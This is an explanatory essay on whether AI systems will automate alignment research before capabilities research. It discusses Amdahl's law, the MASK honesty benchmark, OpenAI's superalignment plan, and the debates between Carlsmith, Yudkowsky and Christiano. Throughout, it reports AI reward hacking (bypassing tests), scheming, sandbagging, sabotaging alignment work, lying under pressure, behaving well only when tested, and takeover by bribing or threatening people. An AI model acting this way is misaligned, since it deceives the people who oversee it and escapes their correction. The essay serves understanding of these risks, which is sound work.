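# Whether automated alignment research would arrive before or after automated capabilities research

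## Alignment research, capabilities research and the plan to automate both

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do part of the research behind the next ones. Some of this is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Some is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. (Safety research is broader and also includes testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring systems in use.) OpenAI wants to automate both capabilities and alignment research, and some people who fear very capable AI have put much of their hope in automated alignment research. But if AI systems reach expert level in capabilities research well before they reach it in alignment research, they may improve faster than anyone learns to align them.

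### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that a training algorithm sets. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the model predicts the text wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but which developers have not yet adapted for a particular purpose.

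Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The reward can come from people who judge the model's answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Developers alternate between training the model this way and testing it until it meets their specifications.

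Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which let researchers compare models. Benchmark scores tend to overstate what models can do. Some models were trained on the questions, and systems often do worse in ordinary use than their pre-release scores suggest.

### A day's work in each field

Suppose a capabilities researcher has an idea for changing the training algorithm so that a model can be trained with less computing power. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it on the same text, and plots each model's prediction error against the computing power used. If the changed model reaches the same error with a tenth less computing power, she tries again with a bigger model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own research in similar terms. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations,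 build the infrastructure to test the improvements at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge the best ideas into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others. But when the work goes well, it produces a numerical result that researchers mostly agree on how to interpret.

An alignment researcher might spend the same day finding out whether a model lies under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes under pressure, intending someone to believe it. The model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it. The definition compares the statement with this belief because a model that gives a false answer may simply be mistaken.

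The researcher starts with a question whose answer she knows, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%). She asks the model this question three times in neutral terms to establish its belief. Then she sets up a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as a grant proposal or a press statement, and records the model's statement. A second language model reduces each answer to a plain value, and an ordinary program compares the values. If the model evades the question or has no stable belief, the example does not count as a lie. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie. A separate accuracy score compares the model's belief with the truth.

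When Ren and colleagues tried this on 30 models in early 2025, no model they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but one pattern in the results is still useful. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attributed the differences in honesty largely to choices in design and fine-tuning.

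The alignment researcher also gets a number, but it is a measurable proxy for what she cares about. The second model may misjudge an answer. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. A more difficult problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave well only during it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

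Alignment and capabilities researchers nevertheless do much of the same daily work. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, divided alignment research into two kinds of work. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which includes writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is everything else, from deciding how to make progress in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to choosing what to try after finishing a paper. He thought the second category was large, because experts still disagree about which directions are promising. He expected AI systems to get good at the engineering as machine learning advanced generally, so his team's job would be to automate the rest.

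### How an AI researcher could go wrong

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that the scorer's designer did not intend. For instance, a model told to make a program pass its tests might find a way around the tests and leave the program broken. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that models already do this on the kind of coding task that makes up much of capabilities research.

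Scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, is more serious. A scheming model might plant flaws in the alignment research it is given, or it might sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. It is an open question whether scheming will arise by default in the systems developers want to use, and Carlsmith treats its absence as one way the plan could succeed.

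Scalable oversight, the main family of remedies for work that people struggle to check, uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In the simplest version, one model writes code, a second model writes a critique, and a person decides whether the bug it describes is real, which is much easier than finding the bug unaided. OpenAI tried something close to this with written summaries. *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that critical comments from a model raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average.

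Filan raised the concern with Leike that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and that each round of training would then build on the error. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and wanted to measure the effect. He suggested that researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model and see how much effort it took to get that model past the oversight.

### The plan to automate alignment research

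The plan goes back to March 2022, when Leike published an essay on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, about a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In software, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Here, it meant a system that could speed up alignment research and was aligned well enough for that job. People would need to build only this system, which would then help them align its more capable successors, instead of working out how to align every future system themselves. Leike relied on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than having it, which he later repeated to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If so, a model could propose many ideas and people could pick the good ones.

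He also acknowledged that a system close in design to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, because the daily work of the two fields is so similar. But he thought machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway.

By August 2022 the idea was company policy at OpenAI. Leike and two colleagues set out three lines of work: training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more of their time reviewing what the models produced. OpenAI listed as a limitation that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the plan would yield little help.

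OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a dedicated team that July, led by Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would run on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to find a training signal for work that people find hard to evaluate, and to search the trained model for bad behaviour and signs of problems in its internals. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught them.

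Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The difference matters if people's hours limit total output, because output can then rise at most 100-fold when people must still do 1% of the work, and at most 1,000-fold when they must do 0.1%.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and moved its work into other research groups, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Both leaders left. Leike said when he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products"; Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, where his new team was to resume automated alignment research, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic has since published a study from its fellows programme of whether models can help to align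 models.

In April 2025, Carlsmith restated the idea of an alignment MVP more strictly than Leike had. He defines it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, whereas Leike asked only for a system that accelerates the research. A system could meet Leike's definition years before it met Carlsmith's, so the choice of definition affects any claim about what comes first.

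Carlsmith also gives an argument for taking this route. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too. They might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to build the superintelligence. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success. But developers would have to evaluate the research well enough, prevent scheming or get good work out of models despite it, and find enough time, data and computing power, and he thinks they could plausibly fail at any of these. After reaching the milestone, people could still supervise the AI researchers and intervene when they saw a problem.

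### The plan to automate AI research in general

Carlsmith observes that people take automation for granted in capabilities research. They imagine AI systems taking over more and more of the work until the systems do it better than people, and hardly anyone imagines humans building superintelligence by hand.

OpenAI has given dates for that process. In a livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems able to do more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an intern-level system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as its target for an "automated AI researcher", which would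 be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI presents automating capabilities and alignment research as a single plan. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company wrote. In the same post, it warned that it could not assume that progress in alignment and safety would keep pace. The two statements are compatible only because the first is about whether such a system could do alignment research, not how well it would do it or whether anyone could rely on its results.

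### Why the order matters

In the essay before his piece on automating alignment research, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems do research that produces even better ones. In the safety loop, people get safe access to capable AI systems and use them to get better at handling the next, more capable ones. This includes improving alignment research, cybersecurity and the means of slowing down when the risk is too high.

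Carlsmith distinguishes the range of capabilities that people can handle safely from the frontier, meaning the most capable systems in existence. The capabilities loop pushes the frontier outward. The safety loop has to widen the safe range fast enough to stay ahead of the frontier, or else hold the frontier back. If AI labour drives the capabilities loop while the safety loop still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, Carlsmith expects disaster, at least if the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody restrains capabilities for long. The capabilities loop can also start with AI labour that nobody has shown to be safe, though this is dangerous, whereas the safety loop by definition needs safe access to AI labour.

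On this view, the best time to slow AI development may be what he calls a "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He is unsure that it will exist. Systems might become dangerous before they become useful enough, or frontier systems might pass through the sweet spot too quickly for anyone to benefit.

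Some people reject this plan because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a stronger form of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. He says they think even that progress would require humans with enhanced abilities, and probably a long pause in AI development to work out how to enhance them. If they are right, alignment research will come second by default, and plans that rely on AI to do it will fail.

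### The question and the main answers

Which kind of research will AI systems do first at the level of human experts, and which will they speed up first?

There are several reasons to expect capabilities research to be automated first. Developers can more often measure its results with a number and train a model to improve that number. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Some alignment questions are conceptual, with no experiment or proof to settle them, and may require abilities that AI systems acquire late. Companies can sell a more capable system, which gives them a commercial reason to automate capabilities research first. Developers can also tolerate less trustworthy AI labour in capabilities work, because a botched training run usually wastes time and money, while wrongly judging a system safe may leave no chance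 to try again.

The arguments on the other side mostly suggest that both kinds of research would be automated at about the same time, or that alignment would gain more from the same automation. Much of the daily work is common to both fields, so a system that can do it in one can do it in the other. There are far fewer alignment researchers, and Leike argued that equal help would therefore benefit them more. He added that large pre-training runs take months, which leaves time to use each new system on alignment before its successor exists. An automated alignment researcher does not have to compete in the market, so its developers can choose a system they trust over a more efficient one. Reward hacking and poor evaluation hamper capabilities research and much other valuable work as well as alignment research, and Carlsmith expects companies to spend heavily on solving them for their own purposes.

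## What it means for one to be automated before the other

The claim that AI automated capabilities research before alignment research could mean any of four things. One is that AI matches top human experts on every capabilities research task but still falls short on some alignment tasks. Another is that AI speeds up capabilities research by a set factor, such as ten, before it does the same for alignment research. A third is that developers know how to build a very capable system before anyone knows enough to align it. The fourth is that people can rely on AI's capabilities research but not yet on its alignment research. People who use different meanings can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which kind of research was automated first.

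### Expert level on every task

Carlsmith's alignment MVP is a standard of this kind, though it also requires the system to be safe, which makes trust part of the standard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses a slightly different test, calling research automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This test compares end results, so a system could pass while still being worse than people at some steps. Companies might still employ human researchers after that point, because new tools spread slowly or regulation gets in the way.

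The every-task standard is hard to meet because AI systems become good at some things long before others. Leike agreed with Filan that AI would take over one type of task at a time from everyone on his team, rather than replace its members one by one. So AI could do 95% of a field's tasks for years without meeting the standard, and the date it did would depend only on the last few tasks, even if they were a small part of the work.

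### A set speed-up

How much faster a field moves depends on where its time goes. Computer engineers have a formula for this called Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original elapsed time spent on work that AI now does, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If AI works almost instantly, p/s is close to zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p).

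A field can be closer to full automation than another and still speed up less. Suppose that in field A, all the time goes to human work, and AI does 80% of it almost instantly. A fifth of the original time remains, so progress is about 5 times faster. In field B, AI does 95% of the human work almost instantly, but half of the original time was spent waiting for training runs, which take as long as before. The time needed falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 of what it was, so progress is only about 1.9 times faster.

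| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI does | 80% | 95% |
| Original time spent waiting for training runs | none | 50% |
| p | 0.8 | 0.475 |
| Speed-up if AI works almost instantly | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Limit if AI did all the human work instantly | none | 2.0 |

A tenfold speed-up requires p to be at least 0.9, even if AI takes no time. A would reach that speed-up once AI did 90% of the human work. Although AI might reach expert level on every task in B years before it does in A, B would never reach a tenfold speed-up unless somebody shortened the training runs.

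Waiting of this sort is common in AI research. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks of research engineering leave out the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore better evidence of AI's ability than of how fast the field moves.

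The share of output that AI produces can also overstate the share of time it saves. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that by August they completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Saving 80% of the time could have made Anthropic's research five times as fast, but writing code is only part of the job, and people may still have to check the code that AI writes.

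Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much AI progress raises research productivity. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, but stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

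The formula assumes a fixed split between the work that can go faster and the work that can't. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) criticises this assumption for computers, and it is doubtful for research too. When code takes less effort to write, researchers may run more experiments for each idea. The researchers in field B, for example, could start twenty small experiments while they wait for a large one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI agents, similarly mentions that people can use the agents to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner.

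A more flexible model comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It lets plentiful work on some research tasks partly make up for scarce work on others, as when a team runs a hundred mediocre experiments because it has nobody to choose the best one. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

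(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 0, tasks can't replace each other at all and the limit is the same as Amdahl's, so a field where AI does 80% of the tasks can produce at most 5 times as much. At σ = 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses to fit the model to data, the limit rises to about 62.

That is a large difference for a number that nobody knows precisely. The limit also assumes unlimited AI labour, but real AI labour runs on a limited stock of chips, which has to cover more tasks as AI takes them over. In Tadepalli's model, people eventually go back to doing some of the tasks that AI can do, because so little AI labour is available for each one.

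There is very little evidence on whether either field is gaining more from AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, write that it is unclear whether productivity improvements differ between safety teams and other teams. They want companies to find out, starting by testing AI on both kinds of research task and surveying their staff. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would give better evidence but take much more effort.

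### Enough progress, and progress people can rely on

Safety depends on whether alignment results arrive in time, which the size of a speed-up does not determine by itself. Suppose developers will finish a new system in two years, and aligning it takes twenty years of alignment research at the old pace. If alignment research runs five times faster from today, it will have made only half the necessary progress when the system is ready, even if capabilities research never speeds up. Now suppose aligning the system takes only six years of research at the old pace. Alignment research could spend the first year at the old pace and the second at five times that pace and finish just in time, even if capabilities research had sped up first.

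Carlsmith warns that developers could build an alignment MVP and still run out of time to use it. Developers also have to finish the necessary alignment research in time for each new generation of AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes AI development as a series of agents, each of which helps people align the next. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. Alignment research could keep up for several generations and then fall behind.

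Even plentiful results are no use if people can't tell whether to believe them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents with no hidden objectives could still produce a convincing but badly wrong estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. Carlsmith expects that before AI systems can escape human control, some of them will be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. He mainly worries that people won't manage to get that research out of them safely. If he is right, AI could be capable of expert-level alignment research some time before anyone could rely on it to do that research.

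### Research that serves both ends

Alignment and capabilities research have different aims, but some research pursues both. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated blog post, gives training from human feedback as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities. This training makes a model do what people ask, which also makes it a product they will pay for. Leike worked on the method for years at DeepMind, and by 2023 OpenAI was using it as a large part of its work to align ChatGPT.

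Scalable oversight also serves both alignment and capabilities research. Leike calls it a natural continuation of training from human feedback. But Carlsmith considers it clearly central to capabilities research, because a company that wants AI to devise business strategies needs a way to tell good strategies from bad ones. A model that points out bugs in another model's code is useful to anyone who writes code.

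Interpretability is easier to divide between alignment and capabilities. Leike hoped it would reveal something new about a reward model, the model that scores answers during training from human feedback. If researchers found that the reward model favoured flattery, for example, both an alignment team and a product team would want to fix it. Leike also wanted to use interpretability to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that is only pretending to. A capabilities team needs this less, at least while its models' mistakes show up in the results.

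It therefore makes more sense to classify a project by the question it is meant to answer than by its method. A researcher might use human feedback to make a model better at writing code, or to find out whether the model admits mistakes that its human judges would miss. Both projects involve much the same programming, but only the second is mainly alignment research. Some projects will still belong to both fields, and automating them can't put either field ahead. Counting all work on human feedback as alignment research would therefore make alignment look closer to automation than it is. Which field is automated first depends on the work they don't share, such as judging whether a model that does well on an honesty test will also be honest in situations nobody has tested.

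### Whose experts?

Alignment researchers also disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith asks, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?" He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that people in the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. They couldn't work out who was right, even though Yudkowsky considered both men honest. An AI system could therefore produce work that researchers on Christiano's side considered expert-level and Yudkowsky considered worthless.

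Carlsmith points out that one could ask the same question about any science, since some people reject evolution. But biologists overwhelmingly accept evolution, and alignment experts have no comparable agreement. Leike saw this lack of consensus as a sign that the problem is hard and the field immature. It also made him wary of treating alignment researchers' judgements as the correct answers when testing oversight methods, because they might be wrong.

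The same disagreement makes a speed-up in alignment research hard to measure. In capabilities research, if reaching a given benchmark score takes half as much computing power as it did last year, efficiency has doubled, and researchers who disagree about nearly everything else can accept that figure. Alignment has proxies, such as honesty scores, but experts disagree about how much an improvement in any of them matters. Anyone who claims that alignment research is going ten times faster has to specify which results count, and a critic can reply that the hard part of alignment was never in those results.

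One partial solution is to ask about narrower areas, where researchers agree more on what good work looks like. For instance, people who study how to catch a model sabotaging code can at least compare how often their methods succeed. The answer would then be a list of areas with a date for each.

### An order in pieces, or hardly any order

Some kinds of alignment research could be automated before most capabilities research, and others long after it. There are already signs of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. They also report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Both fields need this kind of ordinary engineering.

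Both fields might also be automated at nearly the same time. Developers might train AI on tasks with clear numerical scores until it gained general abilities that carried over to work that is harder to score. One new model could then reach expert level in both fields within months. Carlsmith considers this a plausible way for automation to reach the harder kinds of research, but he warns that it may require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. Even then, the two fields could speed up by different amounts, and people might trust the work in one long before they trusted it in the other.

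How close together the two kinds of research are automated depends on how general the advance in AI is. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities from narrow ones and consider the possibility that AI will become very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Such a system could speed up the search for more efficient training algorithms but be little help in deciding whether the resulting model was safe.

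## Whether alignment research demands more or less ability

If developers trained AI systems equally hard for alignment and capabilities research, the systems would probably reach expert level first in whichever demands less ability. People also have to check the results, but only once the systems can do the work. There are serious arguments that alignment research demands less ability than capabilities research, that it demands more, and that the two demand about the same.

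### The case that it demands less

An alignment MVP only has to match top human experts at alignment research. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control, in which AI systems permanently escape human correction, could also do alignment research at that level. One reason is that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, to make sure that any more capable successors it built pursued its goals.

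Seizing power and doing research take different skills. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a million fast-thinking AIs with the talents of a ruthless dictator would probably be better at taking over than at alignment research. Bribing and threatening people doesn't require understanding how a neural network comes to have goals. The AIs could also put off building successors until they had won, and they wouldn't need alignment research before then. Carlsmith replied that there may be a range of ability in which an AI could take over but not do expert alignment research, though he didn't consider this the central case.

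There is some reason to think this range is narrow. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) points out that developers train AI mainly for research and development, give it tools for that purpose and have many AIs work on it together, whereas humans did not evolve to do research. He therefore expects AI's comparative advantage to be in research rather than in manipulating people, although he holds this view "very weakly".

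Carlsmith's argument compares alignment research with loss of control, so even if he is right, it doesn't settle whether alignment research or capabilities research would be automated first. Suppose AI reaches expert level in capabilities research in 2028 and in alignment research in 2030, and becomes able to escape human control in 2031. Everything he claims would be true, even though capabilities research came first, and it would still be true if the first two dates were swapped.

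The time between an AI that can do expert alignment research and one that can escape control could also turn out to be very short. If that progress would take two years at the old pace, but AI has already made capabilities research ten times faster, it would take about ten weeks. A comment beneath *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) raises a related worry that better training data might take AI systems past human level so quickly that developers would find it hard to stop at one that can do research on its own but isn't much more competent than people.

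Carlsmith's claim would imply that automated alignment research could not come second if any AI that could fully automate capabilities research could also cause a loss of control. Yudkowsky says something close to this last condition in *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. His examples of dangerous systems include one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. But a system that is dangerous only because of the successor it could build may not be any good at alignment research. It might build that successor without knowing how to align it, just as people might.

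### The case that it demands more

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, several of which imply that alignment research is unusually demanding.

He thinks the field is short of ideas rather than engineering. In the version that MIRI published, he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work in practice. He compares the missing methods to the switch from the sigmoid to the ReLU in neural networks. Both are simple functions that a network can apply to the numbers passing through each of its layers. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which carries training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, is simpler and works much better,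 but it took decades for anyone to discover it, test it and make it popular.

But the ReLU came out of capabilities research, so the example suggests that both fields need ideas that are obvious only in hindsight. Yudkowsky would have to reply that capabilities researchers had time to find theirs, because they could keep using sigmoid networks, which worked poorly, while they tried alternatives. He thinks there would be no second chance after the first serious failure to align a dangerous AI, so alignment researchers would have to find their equivalent of the ReLU without decades of trial and error.

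He also thinks that they would have to find flaws that nobody has yet observed. Many of the problems with a superintelligence won't appear in systems that are too weak to be dangerous. One such problem is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If we have no other information and guess that this problem appears about as early as the average one, then about half of the problems will first appear after it. Researchers can try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which problems are coming, produce them realistically and find solutions that still work in much more capable systems.

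According to Yudkowsky, very few people can do alignment research. Reading his list and agreeing with it doesn't meet his standard, because finding its mistakes takes the same ability as writing it unprompted. He doesn't know how to teach that ability. He also doesn't expect much from geniuses in fields where good results can quickly be told from bad ones. They may do worse without that feedback and may not know where the real difficulties are.

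His remarks are about people but apply readily to AI. If developers train a system mostly on tasks with quick feedback, it might become brilliant at capabilities research and still miss the flaw that makes an alignment plan fail. However, his argument sets too high a standard for useful work. Many physicists who could never have invented quantum mechanics did valuable work once others had laid the foundations. An AI could likewise be very useful to alignment research without being able to write *AGI Ruin* from scratch. But Carlsmith's alignment MVP has to do all the work, including any that only a founder of the field could do.

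Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, make a related argument in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in the blog post *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, they write that direct solutions to alignment tend to require understanding far more about intelligence and how to craft it, and that scientists have made little progress on this in seventy years. AI systems improved enormously over that time, so capabilities research evidently doesn't need this understanding. If alignment research does, it demands an ability that capabilities research can do without. The blog post criticizes the book for trying to address mainstream AI researchers while falling back repeatedly on MIRI's older way of thinking. Someone outside MIRI would question whether alignment really requires a theory of intelligence.

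### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees with parts of this. He accepts that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people choose the most tractable research. He expects some of the highest-level questions to depend on careful reasoning to an unusual degree. He also points out that researchers in other fields often choose problems that are just within reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, so nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

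Christiano accepts that people may have only one chance to align the first AI that could overpower them. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before then, which doesn't follow. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, work towards standards of interpretability that they can't yet meet, and study how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. If he is right, an automated researcher wouldn't have to foresee every flaw by thought alone, because it could learn from things that go wrong, as researchers in other fields do.

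Christiano also doubts that past failures tell us much about how difficult alignment is. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down. But he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, and society as a whole has put very little work into alignment. Yudkowsky claims that nobody else could have written his list of difficulties in *AGI Ruin*. In response, Christiano cites a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which he says describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, with about half of them overlapping with that list. He is hardly a neutral judge of the report, but if he is even roughly right, the ability to spot such problems is less rare than Yudkowsky thinks, and an AI has more examples to learn it from.

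They also disagree about how much the AI would have to accomplish. Yudkowsky thinks an aligned AI must do something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and he argues that any system that could do this would itself be dangerous. Christiano thinks no single act needs to be that powerful. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, and could do large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks. A great many systems of expert ability might therefore be enough, in his view, without any one of them being a genius.

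He describes his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument" and concedes that if humans can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems would. He has also retracted one of his more optimistic claims, that the speed and low cost of AI systems would let them make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood most of the world better than people do. He still makes the broader claim that AI will transform the world by that point, but people could still have to do the hardest alignment work themselves.

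### When the people asking are not experts

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth is also pessimistic, but his argument is about the ability of the people using the AI. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't satisfy this request, however skilled he is. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves.

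Wentworth gives an example in which somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is pleased that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this, but of the same kind. Making the AI a better expert wouldn't prevent them, so he advises people who hope to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves.

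This shows that an able AI may not be enough, but it doesn't show that alignment research takes an exceptionally able one. It still bears on ability indirectly. A company that wants a cheaper training method knows roughly what to ask for. If nobody knows what to ask for in alignment, a fully automated researcher would have to work out the right questions as well as the answers, and it might have to explain to its client why the original request made no sense. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. An AI trained to explain its ideas as helpfully as possible could therefore be of some use even to people who know little, at least if they moved slowly and carefully. The reviewer wasn't sure, though, that an AI trained to explain other subjects would explain alignment as well.

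Researchers don't agree on how much of the difficult work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. If he is right, most of what remains is engineering, and an AI could do it without unusual foresight. The article argues instead that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and many more are still to come.

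### The case that it demands about the same

Alignment and capabilities research share most of their daily engineering, and may share other skills too. Christiano thinks AI will come up with ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes, at first in small ways. Both fields use these skills. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

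This argument works better for predicting when AI will speed up research than when it will reach expert level on every task, because the latter depends on the last few tasks that AI learns to do. Leike himself thought that a large part of alignment research was not engineering.

Much of that other part is what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Both fields need it. A capabilities researcher might have twenty ideas for a better training algorithm and only enough chips to test one at full scale. An alignment researcher has to decide whether to spend the next year on honesty tests or interpretability. If AI systems have poor taste, people will have to keep making these choices in both fields.

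A capabilities researcher with poor research taste usually wastes some time and computing power on bad ideas, and can partly make up for it by running many small trials. An alignment researcher with poor taste may fully solve a problem that doesn't matter. So alignment could require better taste than capabilities research, even if both fields rely on the same skill.

### Conceptual thinking in ordinary science

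Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from research that people can evaluate with experiments or mathematics. His standard example of conceptual research is philosophy, and he thinks some alignment research resembles it. This seems to imply that alignment demands a kind of thinking that an AI could do without in other fields.

A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress too. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their signalling chemicals. Some measurements gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same numbers and conclude that the answer depends on the method. The commenter thought one measurement rested on a false assumption. The chemical may leave the gap between two cells well before the cells reabsorb it, so the two methods were timing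 different things. To realise this, a scientist has to ask whether an experiment measures what everyone thinks it does.

An alignment researcher has to ask the same question about an honesty test. The commenter concluded that training an AI on experimental results alone won't make it a good scientist, unless it happens to pick up conceptual thinking on the way. The commenter also concluded that companies have a reason to develop conceptual thinking in AI whether or not they care about alignment, because they want AI that is good at science.

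Carlsmith largely agreed. He accepted that ordinary science involves a great deal of conceptual thinking, as does much work on improving a single number. He replied that his category depends on how people can evaluate research, not on the thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people could check it with mathematics and observation.

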